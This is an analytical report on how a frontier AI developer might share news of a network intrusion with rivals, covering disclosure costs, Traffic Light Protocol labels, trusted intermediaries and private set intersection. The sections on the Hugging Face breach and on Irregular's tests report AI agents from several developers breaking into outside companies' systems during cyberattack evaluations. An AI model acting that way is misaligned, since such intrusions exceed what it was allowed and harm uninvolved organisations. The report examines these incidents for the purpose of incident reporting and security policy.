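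The breach eventually became public. Once the whole staff knew, secrecy depended on every one of them, including those who later left on bad terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. He alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the New York Times published the details in July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

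By the time Fortune (2024) reported the intrusion, OpenAI could no longer choose when to disclose it. The article also covered a second security problem, an OpenAI app that didn't encrypt users' conversations until the company patched it. Business Insider called the hackers the latest addition to OpenAI's list of problems and linked the breach to the company's reputation for secrecy. The coverage was embarrassing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lost customers or investors, or what harm it would have suffered if it had announced the breach in April 2023.

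### The inquiries after Hugging Face

OpenAI's admission in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face had much heavier consequences. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, reported on 10 September that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation. He put 16 questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Lawmakers of both parties made separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

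California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure its tests, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its testing environments. The order may matter more than the fines, which would total $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of the 80 other incidents the state alleges, though the state could argue for a much higher count.

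A few days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a summary of a MediaPost report in the Russian trade publication Sostav. The non-profits want the companies to stop further development, arguing that none of them can adequately control its systems. Rivals that hoped to profit from OpenAI's trouble may have to defend the whole industry, which gives them some reason to help one another avoid the next incident.

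The case is a poor guide to what B would face. OpenAI's agents harmed another company, and the senators and the attorney general want to know why OpenAI let that happen, whereas B would be the victim. OpenAI also spoke after Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so it could not have kept the whole affair secret. Nobody can separate the harm OpenAI suffered from the disclosure from the harm the attack would have done it once investigators traced the attack.

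The lawsuits and inquiries also reveal little about the commercial damage. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News coverage, relays OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data or its commercial services. A company can still lose contracts while its services keep running, and the reports on the suits give no figures for customers or revenue. The case does show how far an inquiry can spread from the event that started it. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California's complaint covers at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A lawyer advising B could cite that as a reason to avoid any attention.

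### When hiding an attack costs more

The same complaint also contains an argument for openness. According to SGGP, California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public, and that it misled people about its safety measures. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they prove true, keeping the other incidents private could hurt OpenAI more than some of the incidents would have by themselves.

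The rule for B can include the expected cost of staying silent, which is the chance that the intrusion comes out anyway multiplied by what B would then lose. Suppose the chance is 10% and the loss is $80 million, made up of the original $50 million and $30 million more because B hid the intrusion. The expected cost of silence is then $8 million. Adding the $2 million benefit of the warning gives $10 million, which is what B expects to lose by reporting in a group with five candidates. If the chance of discovery is higher than 10%, B does better to report, even in a group this small.

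The idea that openness earns trust has some support. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 argument that reporting a breach to a central body shows customers that a company takes security seriously. Hugging Face is a more recent example, and as the victim of an attack it is closer to B's position than OpenAI was. It announced the breach under its own name and, according to SGGP, confirmed that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its models, applications or software packages. The senators and California targeted OpenAI rather than Hugging Face. But Hugging Face was an unusually sympathetic victim, because a much larger company's agents had attacked it, and it doesn't have a secret frontier model whose theft would alarm governments.

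The evidence against concealment is also biased, because outsiders can see what happened to OpenAI after the press exposed the 2023 intrusion but can't count the intrusions that companies have kept hidden. A security chief who knows of several hidden intrusions may reasonably put the chance of discovery well below 10%. At 2%, the expected cost of silence in the example falls to $1.6 million, and B keeps quiet.

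A confidential warning would also earn B only partial credit for openness. If the intrusion became public a year later, B could show that it had alerted the other five developers within days, but its customers might still ask why its competitors heard about it first.

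## What does the Traffic Light Protocol protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Whether B can risk warning the other five developers depends partly on how widely they share the warning. Security teams usually try to control this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of coloured labels that show how far recipients may share information. TLP began in the United Kingdom, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. Version 2.0 replaced the previous version at the start of 2023, and *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still lists it as current.

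### The labels

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, whoever sends the information (the source) chooses its label. The source must make sure recipients understand the label, and it can add other restrictions. Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows.

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only. If B gives a RED warning in a meeting, nobody outside that meeting may hear it.
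- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** also covers the recipient's clients, if they need the information to protect themselves. Clients are those who get cybersecurity services from the recipient.
- **TLP:GREEN** is for the recipient's community, but not for public channels. If the source doesn't define the community, it means everyone who works in cybersecurity defence.
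- **TLP:CLEAR** is for anyone.

Suppose B sends its report to the head of security at each of the other five developers. In it, B gives the internet address that the intruder's software contacted and explains that the intruder used a stolen key to a rented cloud account. A also rents its computing, so it wants an analyst to search its logs for the address and wants its cloud provider to do the same. The table applies FIRST's definitions and the guidance on common cases in the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

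| Label on B's report | Who may read it | May A's analyst search for the address? | May A tell its cloud provider or security contractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | The five heads of security | Only if B agrees, unless A's head of security does the search alone | Only if B agrees |
| AMBER+STRICT | Also staff at the five developers who need it | Yes | Only if B agrees |
| AMBER | Also the developers' security clients who need it | Yes | Only if B agrees |
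| GREEN | Also peers and partners in the community | Yes | Yes, unless B has defined a community that leaves them out |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

Sharing groups differ on when members may share AMBER information with contractors. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, from the financial sector's FS-ISAC, lets a member share it with a service provider whose contract requires confidentiality. CI-ISAC, an Australian centre for critical infrastructure, allows something similar in certain circumstances. A group of six developers would have to settle this in advance, because a member's cloud provider may hold the only logs that show whether an intruder reported by another developer has also been in that member's systems.

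A report marked AMBER could also spread further than B expects. Google and Microsoft, for example, sell security services to other companies, and any of those clients could need a warning about stolen cloud keys. One of those clients might be the bank that B hopes to win as a customer. CISA tells recipients to relabel AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT before giving it to clients. Otherwise each client could pass it to its own clients and providers, and AMBER would in effect become GREEN.

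AMBER+STRICT limits a report to the recipient's organisation, but FIRST's definition of an organisation can be as broad as all the members of a sharing group. If B sent its report to the Frontier Model Forum's staff under this label, they might think they could share it with all six developers. Under CISA's reading, a sharing group's management may pass AMBER reports on to members but needs the sender's permission to pass on AMBER+STRICT reports. B can avoid the confusion by naming the companies that may receive the report.

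### What recipients already know

All these rules apply after someone has received the report. When A's head of security reads about the rented account, they will know that B is the victim, whether the report is labelled RED or CLEAR. CISA also lets people who have received the same information discuss it under any label. The five heads of security could therefore discuss a RED report, without breaking a rule, and rule out companies until only B was left.

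The procedure for exceptions makes anonymity even harder. A must ask the source before showing a RED report to an analyst, which assumes A knows who the source is. If B left its name off the report, an intermediary has to relay A's question and B's answer.

TLP also does little to limit how recipients use what they learn. AMBER's need-to-know rule should keep the report from A's sales staff, but A's head of security can still draw on it when advising the executives who are bidding for the bank's business.

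TLP is also not legally binding and does not override legal obligations, according to CISA, so a RED label would not excuse a recipient from a duty to hand over documents. Someone who forwards a RED report breaks a convention. In a group of six this could be serious, since the other members might stop sending that company anything, but they would first have to find out which company forwarded the report.

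### Rules that cover some of the gaps

The Chatham House Rule does almost the reverse of the Traffic Light Protocol. People at a meeting held under it may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it, who else was there or whom any of them work for. If B described its intrusion at such a meeting, A's head of security could tell the analyst everything except where the story came from. Everyone at the meeting would still know that B was the victim, and the analyst could still work it out from the rented account.

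*Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) sets out a more detailed FIRST scheme for automated exchanges. A sender can forbid recipients to name it when they pass information on, though the scheme includes a warning that readers may still work out the source from the content. A sender can also require recipients to contact it before they act. MacDonald and colleagues give the example of a report from which a recipient could work out the redacted details and identify the affected parties, which is exactly B's problem. However, this policy isn't a legal agreement either.

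The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) deals with the attacker. It first appeared in 2016 in MISP, a software platform for exchanging threat data. As ANSSI (2022), France's national cybersecurity agency, points out, an outsider can learn what an organisation knows by watching how it handles an indicator. If A suddenly blocks the address in B's report, the intruder may realise that somebody has found it. PAP therefore limits what recipients may do, using the same colours as TLP:

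| PAP label | What A may do with the address |
|---|---|
| RED | Search logs that it has already collected, on an isolated system |
| AMBER | Also search its live systems and set up alerts, but not block traffic |
| GREEN | Also block traffic to and from the address |
| CLEAR | Anything lawful |

ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* add that under PAP:RED or PAP:AMBER, recipients may not upload a suspicious file to an online analysis service that could share it with others. ANSSI puts both a TLP and a PAP label on its own information, and uses only eight of the sixteen possible combinations. B would naturally choose TLP:AMBER with PAP:RED, which ANSSI recommends when several organisations need protection and the attacker must not suspect that anyone has noticed. Under those labels, A might find the address in its logs but not be free to block it.

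PAP does not protect B from its rivals. ANSSI even recommends, as a security measure, that organisations record who sent the data, who received it and when. That record would help B trace a leak, but it would also have to name B.

A contract can restrict use and give B a legal claim if a recipient ignores the restriction. FS-ISAC has written TLP into its operating rules, which gives the labels more weight than they have alone. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement goes further by limiting use to safety and security, though B would still find it hard to prove that a rival had broken the terms.

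There appears to be no public evidence that the Frontier Model Forum uses TLP. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that it has designed "information-sharing protocols and policies", which it has not published and which may well include labels. Neither its March 2025 announcement nor its May 2026 brief mentions labels. The announcement restricts sharing to member firms, as a GREEN label would if the sender defined the community as the six members. But it doesn't specify who inside a member company may read a report, or whether that company may tell a contractor.

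### The cost of a strict label

RED seems the obvious choice for a company worried about exposure. How much it helps depends on how many people would otherwise read the report. Suppose that each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a way that exposes B publicly, and that readers act independently. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For five readers under RED this is 0.5%. If 20 people at each developer read the report under AMBER+STRICT, it is 9.5%.

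Under the same invented figures as before, public exposure would cost B $45 million, the risk that rivals identify it costs $1 million on average, and the warning is worth $2 million to B. B can then accept a leak risk of about 2.2%, which allows 22 readers, or roughly four at each developer. AMBER+STRICT would allow too many readers unless B also limited their number, which FIRST's rules permit.

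RED passes this test easily, but it may reduce the warning's value. If five heads of security have no time to search logs themselves, nobody finds the intruder, and B gets nothing useful back. If the warning's value to B fell to $1 million, the risk from rivals alone would cancel it out, and B would have no reason to send anything.

MacDonald and colleagues explain that TLP was originally meant to save time by telling recipients in advance whom they could share with, so they didn't have to ask. RED loses most of that advantage. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, from the retail and hospitality sector, adds that people should normally exchange RED information verbally or in person. This works for describing how an intruder behaved, but a common type of file fingerprint is 64 characters long and tedious to copy down by ear.

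There seem to be no good figures on how often people choose the wrong label or violate the right one. Overly strict labels are at least a familiar complaint, since the first question in CISA's guide is about what to do when a label stops you from telling someone who needs to know. CISA suggests asking the source for permission, having the source add that permission to the label, or making a standing agreement. A standing agreement would suit a group of six, which could agree once that every member may tell its cloud provider.

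The better documented problems are differences in how people interpret the same colour. ANSSI lets a recipient share RED information with a clearly identified team inside the company, whereas FIRST restricts it to the individual. ANSSI applies this rule only to information it produces, so a French analyst has to check where a RED report came from before showing it to a colleague. FIRST has also been inconsistent in one table of its 2019 policy, where the heading for a RED setting limits sharing to the original recipient and the affected organisation, but the explanation beneath it allows the recipient to tell other staff in its own organisation.

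Old software can cause the same problem. CISA (2022) adopted TLP 2.0 in November 2022 but planned to keep its automated indicator feed on version 1.0 until October 2024. Version 1.0 has no AMBER+STRICT label, so companies using the feed before the upgrade could not have chosen it. On phone calls, CISA tells listeners to assume that information is CLEAR if the speaker gives no label, so if an engineer at B forgets to say "RED", the rule allows listeners to share the information with anyone.

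The two cases involving CERT in the early 2000s show that confidential security reports can leak. They happened more than a decade before FIRST published its TLP standard, and nothing suggests that a coloured label would have stopped a hacker from intercepting the documents. In *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*, Millar attributes TLP's effectiveness to its simplicity. That is a good reason not to add a label for every misunderstanding, although B's case seems to need at least two.

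### Splitting the report

B can avoid some of this trade-off by sending two documents. The first, labelled RED or AMBER+STRICT, describes the stolen key, the systems the intruder crossed and how close the intruder came to the model weights. The second lists only the address, the file fingerprint and the domain name. B labels it GREEN so the other developers can load it into their tools and give it to their cloud providers. If B doesn't want the attacker to notice, it can also mark the list PAP:AMBER, which lets recipients search for these items but not block them.

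TLP also allows several labels in one message, as long as the sender marks where each part begins and ends. Separate documents are safer because busy people forward whole messages.

B could send every developer the list first and offer the full account only to a developer that finds a match. If D finds the address in its logs, it needs the full account, and because it is also a victim, it has its own reasons to be discreet. The other three or four developers may never need to read more than the list.

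This works only if the intruder reuses its tools. A careful intruder may use a new address and domain for each target and alter its files slightly so that their fingerprints differ. The other developers would then find none of B's indicators and might conclude that they are safe. The list may also identify B, for example if it includes the domain of a fake B login page and that domain contains B's name.

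The method is the part of the warning that helps against such an attacker, and it is in the restricted document. B could turn the method into general advice, such as "Replace old keys to rented cloud accounts," and label that advice GREEN. But only A and B rent their computing, so A would still know that the intruder had stolen B's key.

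## Can a trusted intermediary hide where a report came from?

To remove every clue from its report, B would have to know how all five competitors get their computing, and it doesn't. A trusted intermediary, which receives reports, removes identifying details and passes on the rest, might know this. B could send it the full account and let it decide what the others can safely see. But people outside B would then know for certain that it was attacked.

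### From B's account to a finished warning

The intermediary first checks that the report comes from a member. Without this check, an attacker could invent a warning and get five developers to replace their cloud keys on the same day, or to block an address that one of their suppliers uses. A login for each member's security team is enough and takes almost no time. The login hides B's identity from the other developers, but not from whoever runs the login system.

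Next, an analyst checks the content. She might ask B for part of its logs, run the malicious file on an isolated machine, and find out whether the "intruder" could be a tester B had hired. These checks don't help hide B's identity, and they may take a day or two. But recipients who don't know the sender can't judge whether its security team is usually right, so they rely on the analyst's judgement.

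The analyst then removes whatever could identify B. Names and addresses are easy to find, and she can rewrite the text to disguise B's style. It is harder for her to see that the rented cloud account points to A or B, because she needs an up-to-date list of each developer's cloud providers, chips and software, which would also be very useful to a spy. With that list she knows to make the detail vaguer, which again makes the warning less useful.

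The analyst can also mix B's information with other material. If the intermediary buys data on malicious addresses from security companies, she can put B's address in a list of 200, and readers can't tell whether any of the six developers reported it. This hides B well, but it only works for indicators, since nobody sells accounts of intruders who got close to a developer's model weights. It also buries the important address among 199 others, and if she marks it as urgent, readers will wonder why she singled it out.

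The intermediary can keep the timing from identifying B by delaying the report, or by collecting several reports and releasing them together. Suppose each of the six developers has two incidents a year worth reporting, and the intermediary waits for reports from three different members. After B's report arrives, the other five developers send about ten a year between them, so the second report arrives after five weeks on average. The remaining four send about eight a year, so the third takes another six or seven weeks. B's warning therefore reaches the others after almost three months, and the intruder may have finished long before then.

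Batching also gives A more reason to suspect each competitor of having had an incident. When A reads a batch of three reports from three of its five competitors, its chance of guessing who sent any particular one is still 20%, but the chance that B sent one of them rises to 60%. A recruiter at A could use that to hint that B has had a break-in, even without knowing which incident was B's.

The intermediary should send the finished warning to all six developers, including B. If it left B out, the others could identify the victim by asking who hadn't received it. B's staff then have to respond as if the warning were new to them.

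Finally, recipients will have questions. A may ask which version of a tool the intruder used, and the intermediary then has to get the answer from B. This takes hours, where a phone call would take minutes, and each answer is another clue that the report came from B. The time an answer arrives can also be a clue if B's engineers work in a different time zone from everyone else. The intermediary can reduce this risk by collecting questions for a day and sending all the answers to everyone.

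### What six members can still work out

If the intermediary does all this perfectly, A still has only five candidates. No amount of editing adds a sixth.

Even so, this may be enough protection for B to send the warning. In the invented figures used earlier, the warning was worth $2 million to B, but B would lose $5 million if its rivals learned of the intrusion and another $45 million if the public did. B would therefore lose more than it gained by sending the warning under its own name. With a perfect intermediary, the rivals have a 20% chance of guessing right, so B's expected loss from them falls to $1 million. Five people at the intermediary know B's name, and five heads of security read the warning. If each of the ten has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing B to the public, that adds about $450,000. The total expected loss is $1.45 million, which is less than the warning is worth,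 so B sends it.

The margin is thin, though. On these figures, B can tolerate about a 31% chance of its rivals identifying it. That chance is 25% with four equally likely candidates and 33% with three, so a single clue that rules out two companies makes silence the better choice again, and the rented account alone rules out four.

The intermediary also can't control clues outside the report, such as what a cloud provider already knows or what heads of security tell one another.

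### Banks and pilots

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, lets members submit reports with or without their names. Anonymous reports go through a members-only system, and other members receive them without being told who sent them. This is the process described above, but with thousands of member firms, many of which use the same suppliers and have the same things to steal. If a mid-sized American bank reports a fake login page for a common payment system, hundreds of similar banks could have sent the report. A clearing house that is the only one of its kind in its country is much easier to identify, even in a group that large. The existence of an anonymous option is also little evidence of how well it works, which would take figures on how many members use it and how often readers guess the sender.

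NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter if something is unclear. According to TinyFish, a technology blog, they then remove the identifying details before anyone else sees the report, and return proof of filing to the reporter. Because the removal is permanent, nobody can ask the reporter any more questions after that.

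The proof of filing matters because the FAA offers limited immunity. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and filed a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation. The immunity gives pilots a reason to report even if they care little about helping others.

According to TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports without a single breach of a reporter's identity. That record would strongly encourage other pilots to report, but it covers only leaks from the system itself, not cases where a captain read a published report and recognised her own co-pilot.

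Size helps the ASRS in two ways. Hundreds of thousands of people can file reports, and many of their flights are alike, so once NASA removes the date and flight number, a report about a plane that descended too early could concern any of a large number of crews. Individual details also matter less when there are many reports. If 80 crews misread the same instruction, NASA can warn everyone about it without describing any one flight closely. Six developers with a dozen incidents a year between them have no such pattern to publish, and B's report is useful mostly for its details.

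Immunity would also do less for B than for a pilot, because B could still lose customers. A pilot mainly fears the regulator, which can promise not to act.

### A proposed exchange for AI incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an attempt to build something like the ASRS for AI. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026. A week later, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. The alliance had more than 120 members by then. Amazon and Microsoft were contributing software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

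According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that gets into somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also have to report some near misses. Incidents would be reportable even if the model's operator believed the target was a simulation.

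Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

These rules offer confidentiality rather than source anonymity. The organisation that a model broke into would learn whose model it was. TinyFish describes the published findings as de-identified, but a company can hardly publish a report on its own incident without revealing itself, unless SAFE publishes it on the company's behalf. The evidence would also identify the developer, because a model version reveals which company made the model. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026),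 the evidence could include prompts, logs, credentials and the versions of the model and its safeguards.

Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows the ASRS, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The comparison mixes up two parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who know which aircraft was involved. The ASRS uses written reports, which are much easier to anonymise than recorder data.

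SAFE also lacks the immunity that pilots get. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the records that members preserve. The alliance is counting on security teams' existing habit of sharing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But NVIDIA helped draft the proposal, and three of the developers with the most to lose were not members.

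SAFE could be most useful for near misses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails. These cases also have no victim who must learn the developer's name, so SAFE could describe what the agent tried and how to stop it without naming the developer.

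The draft recommends neutral governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers. On 2 September the Linux Foundation took over governance of the whole Open Secure AI Alliance, which gives the alliance a neutral host. The alliance's site still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE still needs an organisation to hold the reports and companies that agree to send them.

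SAFE would do little for B in any case, because the reportable events concern AI systems that go where they shouldn't, and B's problem is an intruder in its own network. If the intruder turned out to be an AI agent, whoever ran it would presumably have the duty to report.

### Who would keep the names?

Whoever takes the job will hold a file showing which developers suffered attacks, how the attackers got in and what remains to be fixed. B has several kinds of organisation to choose from, all with an interest of their own:

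| Intermediary | Who usually pays | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | It has an agreement and contacts at all six developers | The members' own executives sit on its board |
| Law firm | One client | It is used to keeping secrets, and the law protects some of them | It may not see that a technical detail identifies B |
| Incident-response company | The company that calls it in | It understands intrusions and can mix B's case with others | It sells to the same developers, and one of them may own it |
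| Independent laboratory | The developers whose models it tests | It knows the models and how developers run them | It depends on a few customers and may have caused the incident |

Ownership is a problem when using incident-response companies as intermediaries. Mandiant, one of the best known, has belonged to Google since 2022. B might trust Mandiant's staff completely and still not want to send a description of its network to a Google subsidiary.

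The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate for an intermediary, because B would not have to negotiate a new contract during an emergency. The Forum designed its legal and technical arrangements to let members share information candidly while protecting their intellectual property. It could become a more trustworthy intermediary by barring board members from seeing unedited reports and by charging fees that don't depend on how much a member reports. It may already do this, but it has not published its procedures.

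A court can order any of these organisations to hand over records. US law protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, but that doesn't cover everything that passes through a law firm. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a report that Mandiant had written for the bank's lawyers about its data breach. B would also risk losing the protection for anything its lawyers passed on to five competitors.

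An intermediary would best protect B's identity by following the ASRS's example and deleting B's name once it has checked the report and answered the first round of questions. It would have to do this routinely, because it generally can't delete records that it expects a court to want. After the Hugging Face breach, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, as The Straits Times reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. An intermediary with a file on the incident could expect a similar request.

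Deletion also limits what an attacker can steal. A single break-in at the intermediary would reveal the weaknesses of six developers and which cloud provider each one uses. If the attacker is the same one who broke into B, it would also learn that B has noticed it. The Forum has a small budget and can't defend itself as well as Google or Microsoft can. It could keep unedited reports on machines with no internet connection, but that would slow its analysts' work.

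### What Irregular knew

Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that tests frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, ended up in roughly this position in the summer of 2026 without seeking it. The company was founded in 2023 and raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. By the end of July, it knew of incidents at several competing developers.

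The models were doing exercises that required them to break into simulated companies and find hidden information. They were not supposed to have internet access. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that access was "unintentionally made available" and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. According to Semafor, one simulated company happened to have the same name as a real website.

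Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts on 23 July, found three incidents itself the next day, and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models. The timing suggests that Anthropic's message led Irregular to check its other clients' tests, but this is a guess. Irregular may have known about some of the incidents earlier, since Google's had happened in May.

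| Developer | How it learned | When it spoke publicly | Had the press named it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | No sign of it |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | No sign of it |
| Meta | From Irregular, on a date it did not give | 5 August | Yes, earlier the same day |
| Google | From Irregular, at the end of July | 18 September | Yes |

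*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) gives the dates of the Anthropic and OpenAI announcements. Meta spoke after The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems. Irregular confirmed the incident only after that report.

Google waited longest. It had known for about seven weeks when the Wall Street Journal published the story and Google confirmed it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need for a public announcement. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought its safety checks had worked, since Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases. However, Google had made sure the three companies knew, according to its statement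 to Reuters, quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. It also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

After the first three developers had come forward, Irregular declined to say whether there had been other incidents, and its later post gave no total, as The Record reported. In September it said that it had told all the affected laboratories in late July. If that is right, it knew about Google, the fourth developer, when it declined to answer. An intermediary should refuse to answer in such cases, and also when it has nothing to hide, because otherwise people could infer from a refusal that there was another case. But a reader who suspected a further case at a member of the Forum had only Google, Microsoft and Amazon left to consider.

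No public evidence shows who told the press about Meta or Google. In Google's case, people at Google, Irregular, three other companies and the authorities could have known something. Even an intermediary that kept every secret could not have prevented a leak from one of the others.

Irregular was also a party to the events, so it would be a poor choice to write a neutral account of them. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated. Griffin and Metz also appear to connect Irregular with the Hugging Face breach, but The Record and Hamit treat that breach as a separate case. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

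If Google had been a member of SAFE, SAFE's draft rules would have covered its case. Counting from the end of July, Google would have had to send SAFE a confidential report in the first week of August and publish a report around the end of the month, unless it decided that publication was not appropriate. It might well have decided that, since it thought it had nothing to announce.

The companies that Google's and Meta's models broke into have stayed anonymous longer than the developers did. When Google confirmed its three cases, nobody had publicly identified the companies involved. The press may have been less interested in them, but they are also much harder to guess, because almost any company with a website could have been one.

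## Can developers compare evidence without showing it to each other?

An intermediary can keep B's name from the other developers, but B has to trust it with the full account. Cryptographic methods let companies compare records without giving anyone a readable copy. These methods work best for narrow questions with exact answers, such as whether B and D have both seen the same internet address.

### Why hashing the list fails

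B could hash its indicators before sending them to D. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. D could hash the addresses in its own logs and look for matches with B's strings. If there were no match, D would seem to learn nothing about what B's indicators were.

But IPv4, the older and still common kind of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion (2³²) addresses. A can hash every one of them and look up B's string in the results. At ten million hashes a second, this would take about seven minutes. *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009), a study of a file-sharing network, describes this as building a reverse dictionary. To prevent it, the researchers had a central manager replace each hash with a number. B would have to rely on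 an intermediary again to do the same.

Longer identifiers don't necessarily solve the problem, because people use only some of the possible values. *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) cites a finding that hashes of 48-bit hardware addresses take little computing power to reverse, because manufacturers have received only part of the range. Domain names have the same weakness, because anyone with a list of registered domains can hash the whole list.

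The six developers could mix a secret key into the hash, which would stop outsiders from computing the hash of every address. But all six need the key to compare their lists, so A could still do this.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. One version builds on the Diffie–Hellman method, which two people can use to agree on a secret over an open line. For B and D it would work like this:

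1. They agree on a very large prime number, p, and on a hash function that turns each indicator into a suitable number below p.
2. B chooses a secret number b, and D chooses a secret number d.
3. B raises each of its hashes to the power b, divides by p, and sends D the remainders. D does the same with its own hashes and d.
4. Each raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power, takes the remainders again, and sends them back in the same order.
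5. Each compares the two finished lists. An indicator that both hold gives the same number on both, because (hᵇ)ᵈ equals (hᵈ)ᵇ.

In this example p is 47, b is 3 and d is 5:

| Indicator | Hash | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's list: the intruder's address | 7 | 14 | **3** |
| B's list: a domain name | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| D's list: the intruder's address | 7 | 28 | **3** |
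| D's list: a file fingerprint | 18 | 27 | 37 |

Both see that the address matches. B also received the number 27 but can't tell what it stands for. B could hash every possible indicator, but it would need d to turn those hashes into numbers it could compare with 27. B could find d by trying every value when the prime is as small as 47, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find it in a useful time when the prime has several hundred digits.

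A match is valuable to two victims of the same attacker. B and D now know they should talk, and they can compare how the intruder got in and what it was after. Each has learned something damaging about the other, so neither has much to gain from leaking it. If B compares lists with A and nothing matches, A can't tell whether B has had an intruder.

The meaning of the match depends on what the lists contain. If both lists contain only traces of confirmed intrusions, B knows that D is a victim. If D listed every address that contacted its network, the intruder may have tried to get in and failed. Both may also have bought the address from the same security company, so they should remove purchased indicators before comparing.

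Each party also sees how long the other's list is. A sudden jump from 20 entries to 400 would suggest an incident, although B can hide this by always padding its list to the same length with random entries. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* describes another option, which reveals only the number of matches. B and D could use that number to decide whether to share more.

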